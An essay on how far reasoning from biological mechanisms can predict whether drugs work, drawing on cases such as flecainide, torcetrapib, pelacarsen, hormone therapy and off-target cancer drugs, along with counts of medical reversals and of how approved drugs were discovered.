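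The philosopher Bennett Holman objects to the usual lesson drawn from this case, that trials are better evidence than mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) summarizes his history of it. Bernard Lown, a leading supporter of the theory that extra beats set off sudden death, wanted to treat only the minority of patients whose irregular rhythm was life-threatening or disabling. Drug companies and the US Food and Drug Administration organized a conference on what evidence the drugs would need for approval. The cardiologist who led it had company funding, invited mostly speakers who favored the industry's position and cut off critical discussion. The agency eventually accepted suppression of the beats as sufficient evidence for approval, and the companies then promoted the theory to doctors as if experts agreed on it.

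Holman's history helps explain why doctors were so confident. It also shows that CAST did not refute Lown, because the trial enrolled only people with mild symptoms or none. (*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later made the opposite mistake by applying the trial's result to many kinds of heart patients it had not included.) But I doubt the inference would have been safe even if the companies had behaved better. Skeptics in the 1980s had good reason to say that the benefit was unproven, but they could not have known that the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

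### Torcetrapib, pelacarsen and beta-carotene

The surrogate outcome in CAST was weak, since nobody had shown that improving it helped patients. Torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug, improved a much better surrogate and still killed people. It raises HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL. Patients with low HDL have more heart attacks even when statins have lowered their LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, so in theory, as NEJM Clinician explains, raising HDL should prevent some of those heart attacks. A physician told MDedge that no other class of HDL-raising drugs held as much promise.

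Pfizer's trial randomly assigned about 15,000 people at high risk of heart disease to a statin alone or to the same statin with torcetrapib. After a year, torcetrapib had raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL by 25%. Pfizer stopped the trial early, when 82 people taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 taking the statin alone. In the final analysis, the death rate was 58% higher with torcetrapib (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%). This result is especially discouraging because statin trials had already shown that lowering LDL prevents heart attacks. Some harmful effect of torcetrapib outweighed the benefits expected from both higher HDL and lower LDL.

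The investigators could not determine whether torcetrapib killed people through an *off-target effect*, meaning one that works through molecules other than the drug's intended target, or whether blocking CETP is itself dangerous. The most obvious possible cause was blood pressure, which the drug raised by about five points. But the American College of Cardiology's summary, *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), reports that patients whose blood pressure rose more died less often than those whose blood pressure rose less. The drug also increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt.

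Companies kept developing drugs that block CETP. In November 2026 Britain's medicines regulator approved one of them, obicetrapib, to lower LDL (MHRA, *Obicetrapib approved to lower LDL-cholesterol in adults with primary hypercholesterolaemia*, 2026). A large trial of its effect on heart attacks and deaths, with almost 10,000 people, was not due to finish until late 2026 (Fierce Biotech, *NewAmsterdam's stock rises on early sign cholesterol drug improves cardiovascular outcomes*).

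Pelacarsen also failed, though stronger evidence supported it. It lowers lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle whose level is largely inherited. People receive their genes more or less by chance, so comparing those who inherited high and low levels is a little like running a randomized trial. Such comparisons had long suggested that the particle causes heart disease. Campbell (2026), in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, reports that the drug did not significantly reduce heart attacks, strokes and related deaths in a trial of 8,323 people with heart disease and high levels of the particle. Doctors had expected it to save lives, according to Stein (2026), in *A promising new medicine against heart disease fails unexpectedly*. The researchers also looked separately at different groups of patients and different kinds of heart trouble, and CNN's *A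 promising drug for an inherited heart risk flops, stunning doctors* (2026) describes essentially no difference in any of them.

One possible explanation is that the genetic evidence correctly showed the effect of a different intervention. People who inherit low lipoprotein(a) levels have them from birth, whereas pelacarsen lowered levels for a few years in people whose arteries were already diseased. If so, the theory was true but led to a wrong prediction about whether the drug would help these patients.

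Beta-carotene, the orange pigment in carrots, was expected to help prevent lung cancer, but trials found more lung cancer among smokers who took it. It is an antioxidant, so it can neutralize reactive molecules that damage DNA, and people who ate more of it got less lung cancer. Smokers seemed to have the most to gain. In a trial of 29,133 male smokers in Finland, published in 1994, those who took beta-carotene got 18% more lung cancer than those who did not. An American trial tested it together with vitamin A in about 18,000 smokers, former smokers and asbestos workers. The trial ended early, in 1996, after finding 28% more lung cancer and 17% more deaths among those who took the supplements. Researchers have suggested that beta-carotene breaks down into harmful products in lungs exposed to smoke. If so, it could be dangerous for smokers but harmless for most other people.

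### Howick's two conditions

Howick does not conclude from failures like these that mechanistic reasoning is worthless. He argues that a mechanism is never evidence for a treatment by itself, even when the description of it is true. An accurate diagram of the heart's wiring tells a doctor nothing about whether flecainide saves lives until somebody draws an inference from it. The inference can be evidence, but Howick would accept it only under two conditions:

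1. The reasoner's knowledge is "not incomplete": the mechanisms linking the treatment to the outcome have been identified, and so has their behavior when somebody intervenes.
2. The reasoner explicitly allows for complexity and chance, including pathways that work against one another.

The argument for antiarrhythmic drugs fails the first condition because nobody had established how suppressing the extra beats with a drug affects survival. It arguably fails the second too, because its supporters paid little attention to what else the drugs might do to a damaged heart.

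Howick's conditions are easier to apply after a trial than before it. Torcetrapib's developers could have listed every pathway they knew of, found that the balance was favorable, and still had no way to tell that the list was incomplete. Howick gives reasons to expect such gaps. Every swallowed drug passes through the body's metabolism, and he reproduces part of a chart of that system with 49 explanatory notes, some of them admissions of ignorance. He also cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are supposed to treat.

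Radiotherapy for goiter meets the conditions largely because of earlier clinical studies. A derivation needs a lot of testing to reach this standard. It can then replace only the last test in a series, but avoiding that test can still be well worthwhile.

### Does a causal claim need a mechanism as well as a correlation?

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson appear to give mechanisms a bigger role than Howick does. Williamson restates the Russo–Williamson thesis in *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (2019). It holds that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires establishing both that the cause and effect are appropriately correlated and that there is a mechanism that can account for the correlation.

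"Appropriately" means after allowing for *confounders*, which are other factors related to both the supposed cause and the effect. If A is the supposed cause, B the effect and C the confounders, then the probability of B must still depend on A among people with the same C, so that P(B | A, C) ≠ P(B | C). For example, owning bookshelves fails this test as a cause of healthy gums if people with more bookshelves have no less gum disease than others with the same income. The second requirement is only that researchers establish that a mechanism exists, and they may know none of its details.

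Howick replies that doctors often manage without knowing the mechanism. They used aspirin for a century before anyone identified how it relieves pain, and they still do not fully understand general anesthesia. Williamson answers that this is consistent with the thesis. If several large, well-run trials agree and other explanations have been ruled out, the trials show that *some* mechanism must connect the drug to the result. Howick finds this circular and thinks Williamson has conceded that good trials are enough. I think Howick is mostly right about drugs with several strong trials behind them, though Williamson maintains that evidence this good is very rare.

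Williamson and Howick disagree more sharply about a trial of prayer. In 2000 a researcher randomly divided 3,393 patients who had been in the hospital between 1990 and 1996, and had somebody pray for one group, years after the patients had recovered or died. That group turned out to have had slightly shorter fevers and hospital stays. Williamson thinks we should reject the result because nothing known to science could carry an effect backward in time. Howick thinks the trial's own weaknesses are reason enough, because the differences were tiny, deaths did not differ significantly, and the researcher may have picked the favorable outcomes afterward. But even a flawless trial with the same result would not convince many people, so Williamson has the stronger argument here. Theory can be a good reason to disbelieve a test when it is as secure as the rule that causes come before their effects,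 but little in pharmacology is that secure.

Hormone replacement therapy shows why having both kinds of evidence is no guarantee. Estrogen was supposed to improve blood fats, widen blood vessels and reduce clotting, all of which should protect the heart. The correlation was there too. One study compared 2,656 women who took estrogen with 3,437 who did not, and found fewer deaths from every cause except cancer. In 2002 a large randomized trial instead suggested that hormone therapy *increased* heart disease, strokes and breast cancer. There had been a clue in the earlier research, which Howick points out: women who did not take hormones were also more likely to be murdered. Estrogen does not prevent murder, so the two groups must have differed in other ways. (Some researchers still think that the treatment protects the hearts of women in their fifties, since many women in the trial were over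 60.)

Williamson could correctly say that these studies never established the right kind of correlation, because they had not dealt with the confounders. He says something similar about the famous failures of mechanistic reasoning, which he counts as support for the thesis, since it requires an established correlation as well as a mechanism. Although Williamson wants more attention to mechanisms, he is stricter about replacing tests than the critic, Howick. Howick would sometimes accept a derivation alone, while Williamson also wants a correlation, though not necessarily from a randomized trial.

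In 2002 the International Agency for Research on Cancer found only limited evidence in humans that aristolochic acid, a substance in some Chinese herbs, causes cancer. Some years later the human evidence was still limited, but the agency concluded that the acid does cause cancer because laboratory scientists had learned much more about how it acts in the body. A trial that gave people the acid would have been unethical. Knowledge of the mechanism made up for the lack of a trial, but only alongside observations of people who had already taken the herbs.

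### Parachutes and newborn babies

In 2003 two doctors published a satirical complaint that nobody had tested parachutes in a randomized trial. The satire works because the argument for parachutes is strong even without a trial. Air resistance slows the fall, people survive slow landings, and a parachute is unlikely to have a hidden effect that makes it worse than falling without one. Even this argument rests partly on observation, since people have seen many falls with and without parachutes.

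Williamson agrees with the philosopher John Worrall that randomized trials of a treatment called ECMO were arguably unnecessary. In ECMO, a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the blood of babies whose lungs are too immature to supply enough. Observational studies suggested that it raised survival from about 20% to about 80%. Researchers still ran at least five randomized trials, and babies in the comparison groups died.

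Suppose that doctors treat ten babies, each of whom would have a 20% chance of surviving without the machine. If the machine had no effect, the probability that eight or more would survive is about 1 in 13,000. If eight did survive, the machine could be useless only if the doctors had badly overestimated how sick the babies were. With flecainide, by contrast, about 3.5% of the patients on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest, and no doctor could have noticed a change in that figure from ten patients, or even fifty.

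Doctors still had to put the first babies on the machine and see what happened. A randomized trial was unnecessary because the observed effect was large and the mechanism made it believable. It also helped that the machine does one well-understood thing and that the alternative was so bad. Most drugs, by contrast, offer a small benefit to people who would probably have been fine for years, so a small hidden harm is enough to outweigh that benefit.

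### How often does this kind of reasoning fail?

Stories like these cannot answer that question. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* quotes the philosopher Miriam Solomon as saying there are "countless examples" of treatments that made scientific sense but did not work in humans. That is no doubt true, but it would be true at almost any failure rate. If doctors had adopted 5,000 treatments because of their mechanisms, a failure rate of 2% would produce 100 failures, enough to fill a book, and the 4,900 successes would get less attention. When a prediction looks very secure, as with parachutes, researchers may never run a trial that would record its success.

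Selection also hides failures, because nobody discovers that a treatment is useless unless somebody tests it. Without CAST, doctors might have gone on prescribing flecainide to these patients for many more years. The famous cases could therefore exaggerate the failure rate or understate it.

Several groups of researchers have tried to do better by counting *medical reversals*, in which a trial finds that an established practice is no better than an older or lesser alternative. *A decade of reversal* (2013) covers ten years of one leading journal. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, went through up to 15 years of three journals, and *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* did the same for cancer journals over ten years. The results depend heavily on the denominator:

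| Count | Reversals | Share of all the studies of medical practices | Share of those testing an established practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal* | 146 | 11% of 1,344 | 40% of 363 |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 396 | 13% of 3,017 | 24% of 1,644 |
| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* | 64 | 4% of 1,542 | 13% of 495 |

The last column is the relevant one, because a trial of a new treatment cannot reverse an established practice. Of the studies that tested an established practice, 40% reversed it, 38% reaffirmed it, and the rest were inconclusive, though people often quote only the first figure.

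In some of the reversals, a plausible mechanism had misled doctors. Paramedics give weaker and slower chest compressions as they tire, so engineers built a machine to deliver ideal ones. In one trial, 3.1% of the cardiac arrest patients treated with the machine left the hospital with good brain function, compared with 7.5% of those who got compressions by hand. But many other practices on the lists became popular because of observational studies, earlier trials or habit, so the number of reversals does not measure how often mechanistic reasoning fails. Reversed practices also usually just failed to help, rather than having the opposite of the predicted effect. Later reviews confirmed only 209 of the 396 reversals that Herrera-Perez and colleagues found; for the others, the reviews were inconclusive or did not exist.

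The bigger problem is that researchers do not choose practices to test at random. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 established practices are useless. If researchers suspect the right ones, they might test 30 of the useless practices and only 45 of the 900 good ones. Then 40% of the tested practices would fail, although only 10% of all practices are useless. If doctors instead refuse to test the practices they would be most embarrassed to lose, the share of useless practices could be higher than the failure rate in trials. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* finds few reversals in its field, but notes that most of the guidelines' recommendations rest on weak evidence, such as expert opinion or physiological principles, and that robust trials of them may be rare.

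Trials get overturned too. Ruchon, Grad and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence reversals in primary care research*, followed 408 trials that an alerting service had selected for family doctors as relevant and valid. Within 12 to 17 years, later evidence had reversed 9% of them. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 24% and 40% in the other counts, because the service chose good trials, while those counts covered whatever practices researchers had decided to test. A fair comparison would need a list of theory-based predictions written down before anyone knew the results, with every prediction followed to the end. Drug development comes closest to this, since a company has to commit to a mechanism before it pays for a large trial.

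## What it means to know how a drug works

The mechanism a drug company commits to before a large trial is often just one molecule. A drug's *mechanism of action* is the biochemical interaction that produces its effect, and its *target* is the molecule in the body that its makers want it to act on. Statins, for example, block an enzyme that the liver uses to make cholesterol. That interaction is only the first step in the longer mechanism that leads to fewer heart attacks, so a doctor can know a drug's mechanism of action without knowing why patients who take it get better.

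Someone who asks how a drug works could be asking which molecule it binds, what then changes in the cell, what changes in the organ, or why the patient improves. Researchers often know the answer to one of these questions but not to the next.

### From a molecule to a patient

The leukemia drug imatinib and the antidepressant fluoxetine (Prozac) both have a well-established target, but researchers can follow imatinib's effects much further:

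| Level | Imatinib for chronic myeloid leukemia | Fluoxetine for depression |
|---|---|---|
| Molecule | Blocks BCR-ABL, an abnormal enzyme | Blocks the serotonin transporter |
| Cell | Leukemia cells stop multiplying and die | Nerve cells take back less of the serotonin they release |
| Organ | The bone marrow makes normal blood again | Uncertain |
| Patient | Usually lives much longer | Often feels better after some weeks, for reasons nobody has established |

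In this leukemia, two chromosomes exchange pieces and create a gene for the protein BCR-ABL, which keeps blood cells multiplying. In Wang's interview *The Serendipitous Off-Target Explorer*, the cancer biologist Jason Sheltzer describes how Charles Sawyers confirmed imatinib's target in patients. Some leukemias became resistant to the drug, and Sawyers traced the resistance to small mutations in the BCR-ABL gene that stopped imatinib from binding to the protein. If a small change in one protein makes a drug stop working, the drug almost certainly works through that protein.

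Fluoxetine starts to block the serotonin transporter within hours, but patients usually take weeks to feel better. Something slower must happen in between, and researchers disagree about what it is. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist, writes in *Chemistry World* that blocking serotonin uptake may not be the main way antidepressants work. Doctors prescribe fluoxetine because patients in trials improved more on it than on a placebo, a result nobody could have derived from what the drug does to the transporter.

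The diabetes drug metformin lowers blood sugar largely by making the liver release less glucose, but researchers still dispute which molecules it acts on to do this. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* cites metformin as an example of a drug that reached patients without a clear mechanism of action. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require a clear mechanism if a drug is safe and has some benefit, although a company that understands its drug's mechanism well can sometimes shorten or skip the middle phase of testing.

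Even with good knowledge at every level, a doctor may not know what to prescribe. Lowe counts many heart and blood pressure drugs among those whose mechanisms researchers know fairly well. But doctors still find it hard to predict which way of lowering blood pressure will work best for a particular patient, so they try the drugs one at a time.

### How many approved drugs have no known target?

In *A comprehensive map of molecular drug targets* (2016), Santos, Ursu and colleagues tried to match every FDA-approved drug, plus some malaria drugs from elsewhere, to the molecules responsible for its benefit. They found targets for 1,578 of 1,669 drugs, leaving about 5% without an identified target. A team at the drug company Novartis studied 113 drugs that were the first of their kind when the FDA approved them between 1999 and 2013. At least nine of these, or 8%, had an unclear or unknown mechanism.

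Some drugs have no target, but we still understand how they work. An antacid neutralizes stomach acid by ordinary chemistry and does not need to bind any particular protein. *Drug and Clinical Candidate Drug Data in ChEMBL* reports that the mechanism of action field in ChEMBL, a drug database, includes the entries "Unknown" and "Laxative" for drugs with no known or molecular mechanism. "Laxative" describes the drug's effect on the patient but does not explain how the drug produces it.

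The 5% figure probably understates the uncertainty, because Santos and colleagues chose the most plausible target when sources conflicted, and listed all of several related proteins when they could not tell which mattered. Their hardest case was dronedarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats. Its FDA label gives the mechanism as "unknown". One database listed a single potassium channel as its target, and another listed 18 proteins, all with their roles marked as unknown. In early 2016, none of the databases they checked included the channels that recent experiments had identified as the likely reason the drug slows the heart.

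Both estimates also cover only the molecular level. Fluoxetine counts as a drug with a known target, although nobody can explain why it relieves depression. A count of drugs whose mechanism researchers understand from the molecular target to the effect on the patient would be much lower, but no one seems to have made one.

Three common treatments show how long such gaps can last. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade began giving lithium to people with mania in the late 1940s. While looking for a toxin in their urine that he thought caused the illness, he had noticed that lithium salts made guinea pigs docile. The toxin theory was never confirmed, but lithium became a standard treatment for bipolar disorder. Lithium inhibits several enzymes inside cells, and in 2026 researchers still do not know which of these effects, if any, steadies patients' moods.

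The target of paracetamol, which Americans call acetaminophen, is even less certain. Researchers long assumed that it relieves pain as aspirin does, by blocking enzymes that make prostaglandins, but it reduces inflammation much less than aspirin. Many now think that the body converts some of it into a substance that acts on pain pathways in the brain and spinal cord. Recent work also points to sodium channels in pain-sensing nerves elsewhere in the body. These explanations are compatible, so more than one could be correct.

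General anesthetics have better-established targets. Propofol strengthens the effect of GABA, a chemical that quiets nerve cells, and mice with a slightly altered GABA receptor are much harder to anesthetize with it. Ketamine and xenon also make people unconscious, but they act mainly on a different receptor. Nobody has a settled account of how such different changes both cause unconsciousness, partly because consciousness itself has no settled explanation. Anesthesiologists can still use these drugs precisely, because they see the effect within minutes and can adjust the dose, while a doctor who prescribes a drug to prevent a heart attack ten years from now doesn't get that feedback.

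### Cancer drugs that worked without their targets

A wrong account of how a drug works can mislead researchers for years, whereas a missing one is at least a known gap. Sheltzer's laboratory discovered several wrong accounts by accident. His team wanted to find genes that cancer cells need to grow. To test their method, they first disabled the gene for MELK, a protein that other researchers had reported to be essential to cancer cells and that was the target of a drug in clinical trials. The cells kept growing, and for a long time the team assumed they had botched the experiment.

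Lin, Giuliano and colleagues then examined other drugs and targets, and *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs* (2019) reports the results. They used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable the gene for each supposed target and checked whether the cancer cells could grow without it. They also gave the drugs to the altered cells, because a drug that kills cells only by blocking a certain protein should not harm cells that lack it.

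The cells did not need the supposed targets, and every drug the team tested killed cells that lacked its target as effectively as it killed ordinary cancer cells. Ricolinostat, for instance, was designed to block the protein HDAC6, but it killed cells that had no HDAC6. These drugs were therefore killing cancer cells through off-target effects.

Sheltzer mostly blames the mistakes on an older technique, RNA interference. The technique reduces how much of a chosen protein a cell makes, but it can also disrupt other genes. Researchers who used it against MELK and saw cells die could easily conclude that the cells needed MELK. A drug that was supposed to block MELK also killed the cells, which seemed to confirm the conclusion, but both the technique and the drug may have been killing the cells in ways unrelated to MELK.

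CRISPR also has limitations, because the damage from cutting a cell's DNA can affect growth. It removes a protein completely, which could have different consequences from a drug that suppresses 90% or 98% of the protein's activity. A cell might also adapt to losing a protein. These limitations mainly weaken the finding that the cells did not need the targets. They do less to explain why the drugs still killed cells that lacked the targets.

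A bigger limitation is that the experiments measured only whether cancer cells multiplied in a dish. Sheltzer accepts that some of the proteins might help tumors in other ways, such as by encouraging blood vessels to grow toward them. The team also did not choose the drugs at random, so we cannot infer from their results what share of all cancer drugs have the wrong target. The word "common" in the paper's title goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

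Lin and colleagues did correct the mechanism of one experimental drug, OTS964, which other researchers had thought inhibited a protein called PBK. The team grew cancer cells in the drug until resistant ones appeared, and traced the resistance to a mutation in the gene for a different enzyme, CDK11. Sawyers had found the same kind of evidence for imatinib. *Cryo-EM structures of the CDK11-cyclin L-SAP30BP complex reveal mechanisms of CDK11 regulation* later described contacts between OTS964 and CDK11 that are missing when the drug binds to related enzymes, which helps explain why it is selective for CDK11.

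Researchers could then look for cancers that depend on CDK11. In *Targeting CDK11 in Rhabdoid Tumor of the Kidney*, ten mice with a human kidney tumor survived for a median of 46.5 days on OTS964, compared with 37 days for ten mice that didn't get the drug. The researchers used a fairly low dose because earlier studies had found that higher ones severely damaged the bone marrow. The corrected mechanism gave them a reason to try the drug on this tumor, but it took tests in mice to find out whether it helped and how much the animals could tolerate.

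About 97% of the drug and cancer-type pairings tested in clinical trials never gain FDA approval. Lin and colleagues suggest that checking drug targets more strictly before trials could reduce how many useless treatments patients receive. Such checks would also make failures more informative. If a drug thought to target MELK actually works on something else and doesn't help patients, researchers may conclude that MELK is a bad target even though the trial never tested that.

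A wrong mechanism can also lead to a good drug. The cholesterol drug ezetimibe came out of a search for compounds that block an enzyme. Chemists noticed that one compound lowered cholesterol in animals far more than its weak action on the enzyme could explain, so they pursued the effect and set the enzyme aside. Researchers identified the real target only after the drug was on sale.

### Starting from a target or from an effect

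Companies look for new drugs in two main ways. In *target-based discovery*, researchers start with a theory of the disease. They choose a molecule that they believe drives it, then search for compounds that act on that molecule. In *phenotypic screening*, they use trial and error, testing compounds on cells or animals and keeping those that have a useful effect, whatever the target. Drugs found either way still have to go through trials in people, so comparing the two methods is about how well theory helps researchers find candidate drugs.

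Three counts of where approved drugs came from differ widely. Two cover only *first-in-class* drugs, the first to work through a particular target or pathway. The table separates small molecules, which most pills contain, from *biologics*, which are large molecules such as antibodies.

| Drugs counted | Target-based | Phenotypic or otherwise not target-based |
|---|---|---|
| First-in-class small molecules, 1999–2008 (published 2011) | 17 of 50 (34%) | 28 (56%) |
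| First-in-class drugs including biologics, 1999–2013 (published 2014) | 78 of 113 (69%) | 33 (29%) |
| All approved small molecules (Arash Sadri, 2023) | 123 of 1,144 (11%) | 1,021 (89%) |

The 2011 count looked bad for target-based discovery because the industry had strongly favored that approach during those years. According to a commentary in Project Syndicate, identifying a faulty part of the body is not enough, just as someone who can name the parts of a watch may not know how they work together to keep time.

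The Novartis team's 2014 count gave nearly the opposite result, but much of the difference comes from definitions. The team classified nearly all biologics as target-based, since researchers usually design an antibody to bind a chosen protein. The 2011 count had listed its 25 first-in-class biologics separately. Reclassifying them as target-based would raise that count's target-based total from 17 to 42 of 75 drugs, or 56%.

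The Novartis team also reserved the term "phenotypic screening" for tests of large numbers of compounds, which accounted for only eight drugs. They put another 25 in a new category, for drugs whose discoverers started from a compound with known effects, often one from a plant. This reclassification makes large-scale screening look less productive but does not improve the record of target-based discovery, because researchers still found those 25 drugs by following an observed effect.

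People can reasonably disagree about whether to credit a drug to a natural compound or to knowledge of the receptor it acts on. Varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, was developed from a plant compound that scientists had known since 1912 to act like nicotine. Chemists altered the compound so that it would partly activate a known nicotine receptor.

In the Novartis team's data, the median drug that did not come from a target took 25 years from the first relevant publication to approval, and all but four of these drugs began before 1985. Modern methods for working with targets became available only later. Approvals around 2000 therefore partly reflect how people looked for drugs in the 1970s, when they had little choice but to start from effects.

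This problem is worse for Sadri's review, which covers about 150 years of research. For much of that time nobody could isolate a human protein, let alone test thousands of compounds against it. *Types is Types* (2023) quotes a summary of the review that gives the figures in the table. Technology Networks puts the target-based share at about 9% and adds that even those drugs often worked through off-target mechanisms. According to Sadri, target-based drugs have never outnumbered phenotypic ones in a year's approvals, but the Novartis team found that they did in almost every year from 2003 to 2013. Both claims cover those years, so the disagreement must come from how each count classified drugs and which ones it included.

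Sadri also concludes that target-based discovery would remain less efficient even if researchers could record a compound's effects on every component of the human body. Counts of past drugs can't establish this, because nobody has worked with anything close to such a record.

None of the counts includes failed projects. If companies ran equal numbers of target-based and phenotypic projects, then with 17 successes against 28, a phenotypic project was about 1.6 times as likely as a target-based one to produce a new kind of drug. If they ran nine target-based projects for every phenotypic one, it was about 15 times as likely. Companies do not publish lists of their abandoned projects, so the true ratio is unknown.

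The 2011 count also included 164 *follower* drugs, which came after a first-in-class drug. Of these, 83 were target-based small molecules and only 30 came from phenotypic screening. It makes sense that targets are a better guide here, because the first drug's trials have already tested part of the theory and shown that acting on the target helps patients. Human genetic evidence can support a target before any drug exists, though less directly.

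### What a known mechanism is good for

Knowing a drug's mechanism helps doctors in several ways, including dosing, even when it cannot replace a trial. A few weeks after prescribing a statin, doctors can measure the patient's cholesterol and change the dose if the level has hardly changed, instead of waiting years to see whether the patient has a heart attack. This works well because trials have connected lower cholesterol on statins with fewer heart attacks. Doctors can also find a good dose without knowing the mechanism. With lithium, they measure the drug's concentration in the blood and aim for a range that experience has shown to be useful and reasonably safe.

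Regulators can use mechanisms to warn about a whole class of drugs. *Addressing Challenges in Targeted Therapy for Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* explains that when a drug does harm by acting on its intended target, other drugs with that target tend to do the same harm. Drugs that block a growth-signal receptor called EGFR often cause skin rashes, and those that block a signal for blood vessel growth often raise blood pressure. A doctor can expect these problems from a new member of the class before anyone has tried it. Off-target harms usually do not carry over to other drugs in the class. Osimertinib, which blocks EGFR, can damage the heart, but gefitinib, another EGFR blocker, does not seem to. This is why it mattered so much whether torcetrapib killed people through its target, CETP, since that would have made every other CETP drug suspect.

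Antidotes are perhaps the clearest success of reasoning from how a drug works. Opioids slow breathing by activating a receptor in the brain, and naloxone reverses an overdose by displacing them from that receptor. When a new illegal opioid appears, doctors can be fairly confident that naloxone will work against it, although they may have to adjust the dose. Paracetamol also has a very good antidote, and researchers understand how the drug poisons people much better than how it relieves pain. In an overdose, the liver turns some of the drug into a toxic product and runs out of the substance that normally neutralizes it. The antidote, acetylcysteine, helps the liver make more of that substance and prevents most serious liver damage if patients get it early enough.

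Knowing a drug's mechanism can also help doctors choose which patients to treat. The breast cancer drug trastuzumab acts on a protein called HER2, so doctors test tumors for HER2 before prescribing it. Sheltzer says in his interview with Wang that a drug which prolongs survival is "terrific" even if nobody is sure how it works. But he hopes that doctors will eventually sequence each patient's tumor and choose drugs to match its mutations, which requires knowing what the drugs actually do.

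Suppose that 20 of 100 patients have tumors that depend on a drug's target, and that the drug shrinks half of those tumors and no others. It will help 10% of patients if doctors give it to everyone, and 50% if they give it only to those 20. If the company is wrong about the target and selects 20 patients by testing for an unrelated protein, only about two of them will benefit, and doctors will turn away about eight of the ten people the drug could have helped.

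## Predicting side effects

A company can be right about its drug's target and still fail to predict the drug's side effects. Some come from acting on the intended target. Tacrolimus, which prevents patients from rejecting transplanted organs, suppresses the immune system so broadly that it also leaves them open to infections. Other side effects are off-target, meaning that they come from acting on something else in the body. The diet drug combination fen-phen damaged heart valves because the body converts one of its ingredients into norfenfluramine, which activates a serotonin receptor on the valves. *Idiosyncratic* reactions affect a few patients because of something unusual about them. The epilepsy drug carbamazepine occasionally causes Stevens-Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels away, and the risk is much higher in people with one variant of an immune gene.

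| Kind of harm | Example | What could reveal it before the drug is on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Through the intended target | Infections on tacrolimus | Knowledge of what the target normally does, earlier drugs with the same target, or animals in which the target works as it does in people |
| Off-target | Valve damage from fen-phen | Tests of the drug and its breakdown products against many other proteins, or animal studies |
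| Idiosyncratic | Stevens-Johnson syndrome on carbamazepine | Usually nothing, unless a very similar drug has already caused it |

It can be hard to tell whether a harm came through the intended target, as it was with torcetrapib.

### Testing a drug against a panel of proteins

Companies look for off-target harms before they give a drug to anyone. The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Test the drug on a panel of proteins that researchers have linked to side effects, and find the concentration that produces half the maximum activity on each, called the AC50.
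2. Estimate the highest concentration the drug will reach in patients' blood, counting only *free* drug, which is not stuck to blood proteins and can therefore act on tissues.
3. Divide the AC50 by this concentration to get the *safety margin*.
4. If the margin is small, infer that the drug may cause the side effects linked to that protein.

In the simplest model of binding, a drug with a safety margin m binds to 1/(1 + m) of the protein's molecules. That is half of them at a margin of 1, about 9% at 10 and about 1% at 100.

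*A preclinical secondary pharmacology resource illuminates target-adverse drug reaction associations* (Sutherland, Yonchev and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest public set of such measurements. A team at Novartis tested 1,958 drugs using 200 laboratory tests, though not every drug went through every test. The results show why potency alone can mislead. The cancer drug sunitinib acted on about half of the proteins it was tested on, but so little free drug circulates in the blood that only its intended action had a margin below 10. The antibiotic cefepime looked inactive by the usual standard, but it reaches such high concentrations that six weak off-target effects might matter. The median margin was 2.4 for drugs acting on their intended targets, 80 for off-target activities already in the literature, and 353 for previously unpublished ones, so most of the unpublished activities probably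 never affect a patient.

However, the margin is only a rough guide. A company that ignored every activity with a margin above 10 would miss 28% of the intended actions in this data, which are presumably what make the drugs work. A drug may build up in a tissue, or a breakdown product may cause much of its effect, and the concentration of the original drug in the blood would reflect neither. Sutherland and colleagues also expected margins to predict known side effects better than raw potency did, but found the opposite. This helps chemists, who rarely know the blood concentration early on, but it casts some doubt on the theory behind step 3.

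A panel also covers only a small part of the body's chemistry. Companies usually test fewer than 100 proteins, according to *Novel Computational Approach to Predict Off-Target Interactions for Small Molecules* (Rao, Gupta and colleagues, 2019). The paper describes a program, developed at the drug company AbbVie, that covers more than 7,000. For 15 of the company's compounds, the program found about 57% of the off-target interactions that laboratory tests had confirmed.

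### Why a confirmed binding is not a confirmed side effect

A computer can also predict which proteins a drug will bind before anyone runs the panel. *Large Scale Prediction and Testing of Drug Activity on Side-Effect Targets* (Lounkine, Keiser and colleagues, 2012) describes a program that did this for 656 marketed drugs and 73 proteins linked to side effects. The program compared each drug's chemical structure with those of all the molecules known to bind each protein. If the overall resemblance was much greater than expected by chance, it predicted that the drug would bind the protein too. This is a learned model, since it relies on past binding results and contains no account of how a drug fits into a protein.

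The researchers set aside predictions that were already in the public database the program had used. They checked 1,042 of the others:

| Result | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Found in private databases that the program had not used | 348 |
| Confirmed in new laboratory tests | 151 |
| Ambiguous in new tests | 65 |
| Disproved in new tests | 478 |

The first two rows make up 48% of the total, which is why the usual summary is that half the predictions were right. But the private databases could hardly have shown a prediction to be wrong. Such databases mostly record activity that somebody has found, as Sutherland and colleagues later confirmed, so a wrong prediction would have been missing from them. Of the 694 predictions that went to the laboratory, 22% were confirmed. That is still useful, because the drugs acted on about seven of the 73 proteins on average, so random guesses might have been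 right about 10% of the time. A quarter of the newly confirmed proteins also did not resemble any known target of the drug, so a biologist would have had little reason to test them.

These results don't show that any of the drugs harm people. Lounkine and colleagues counted a binding as confirmed if the drug had half its maximum effect below 30 micromolar, a concentration that many drugs never reach in the blood. The antiseptic chlorhexidine acted on 34 of the 54 proteins tested, more than any other drug, but people use it on their skin, which absorbs very little of it. A drug can also reach a protein without causing an effect the patient notices, because the body compensates or the drug has an opposing effect elsewhere.

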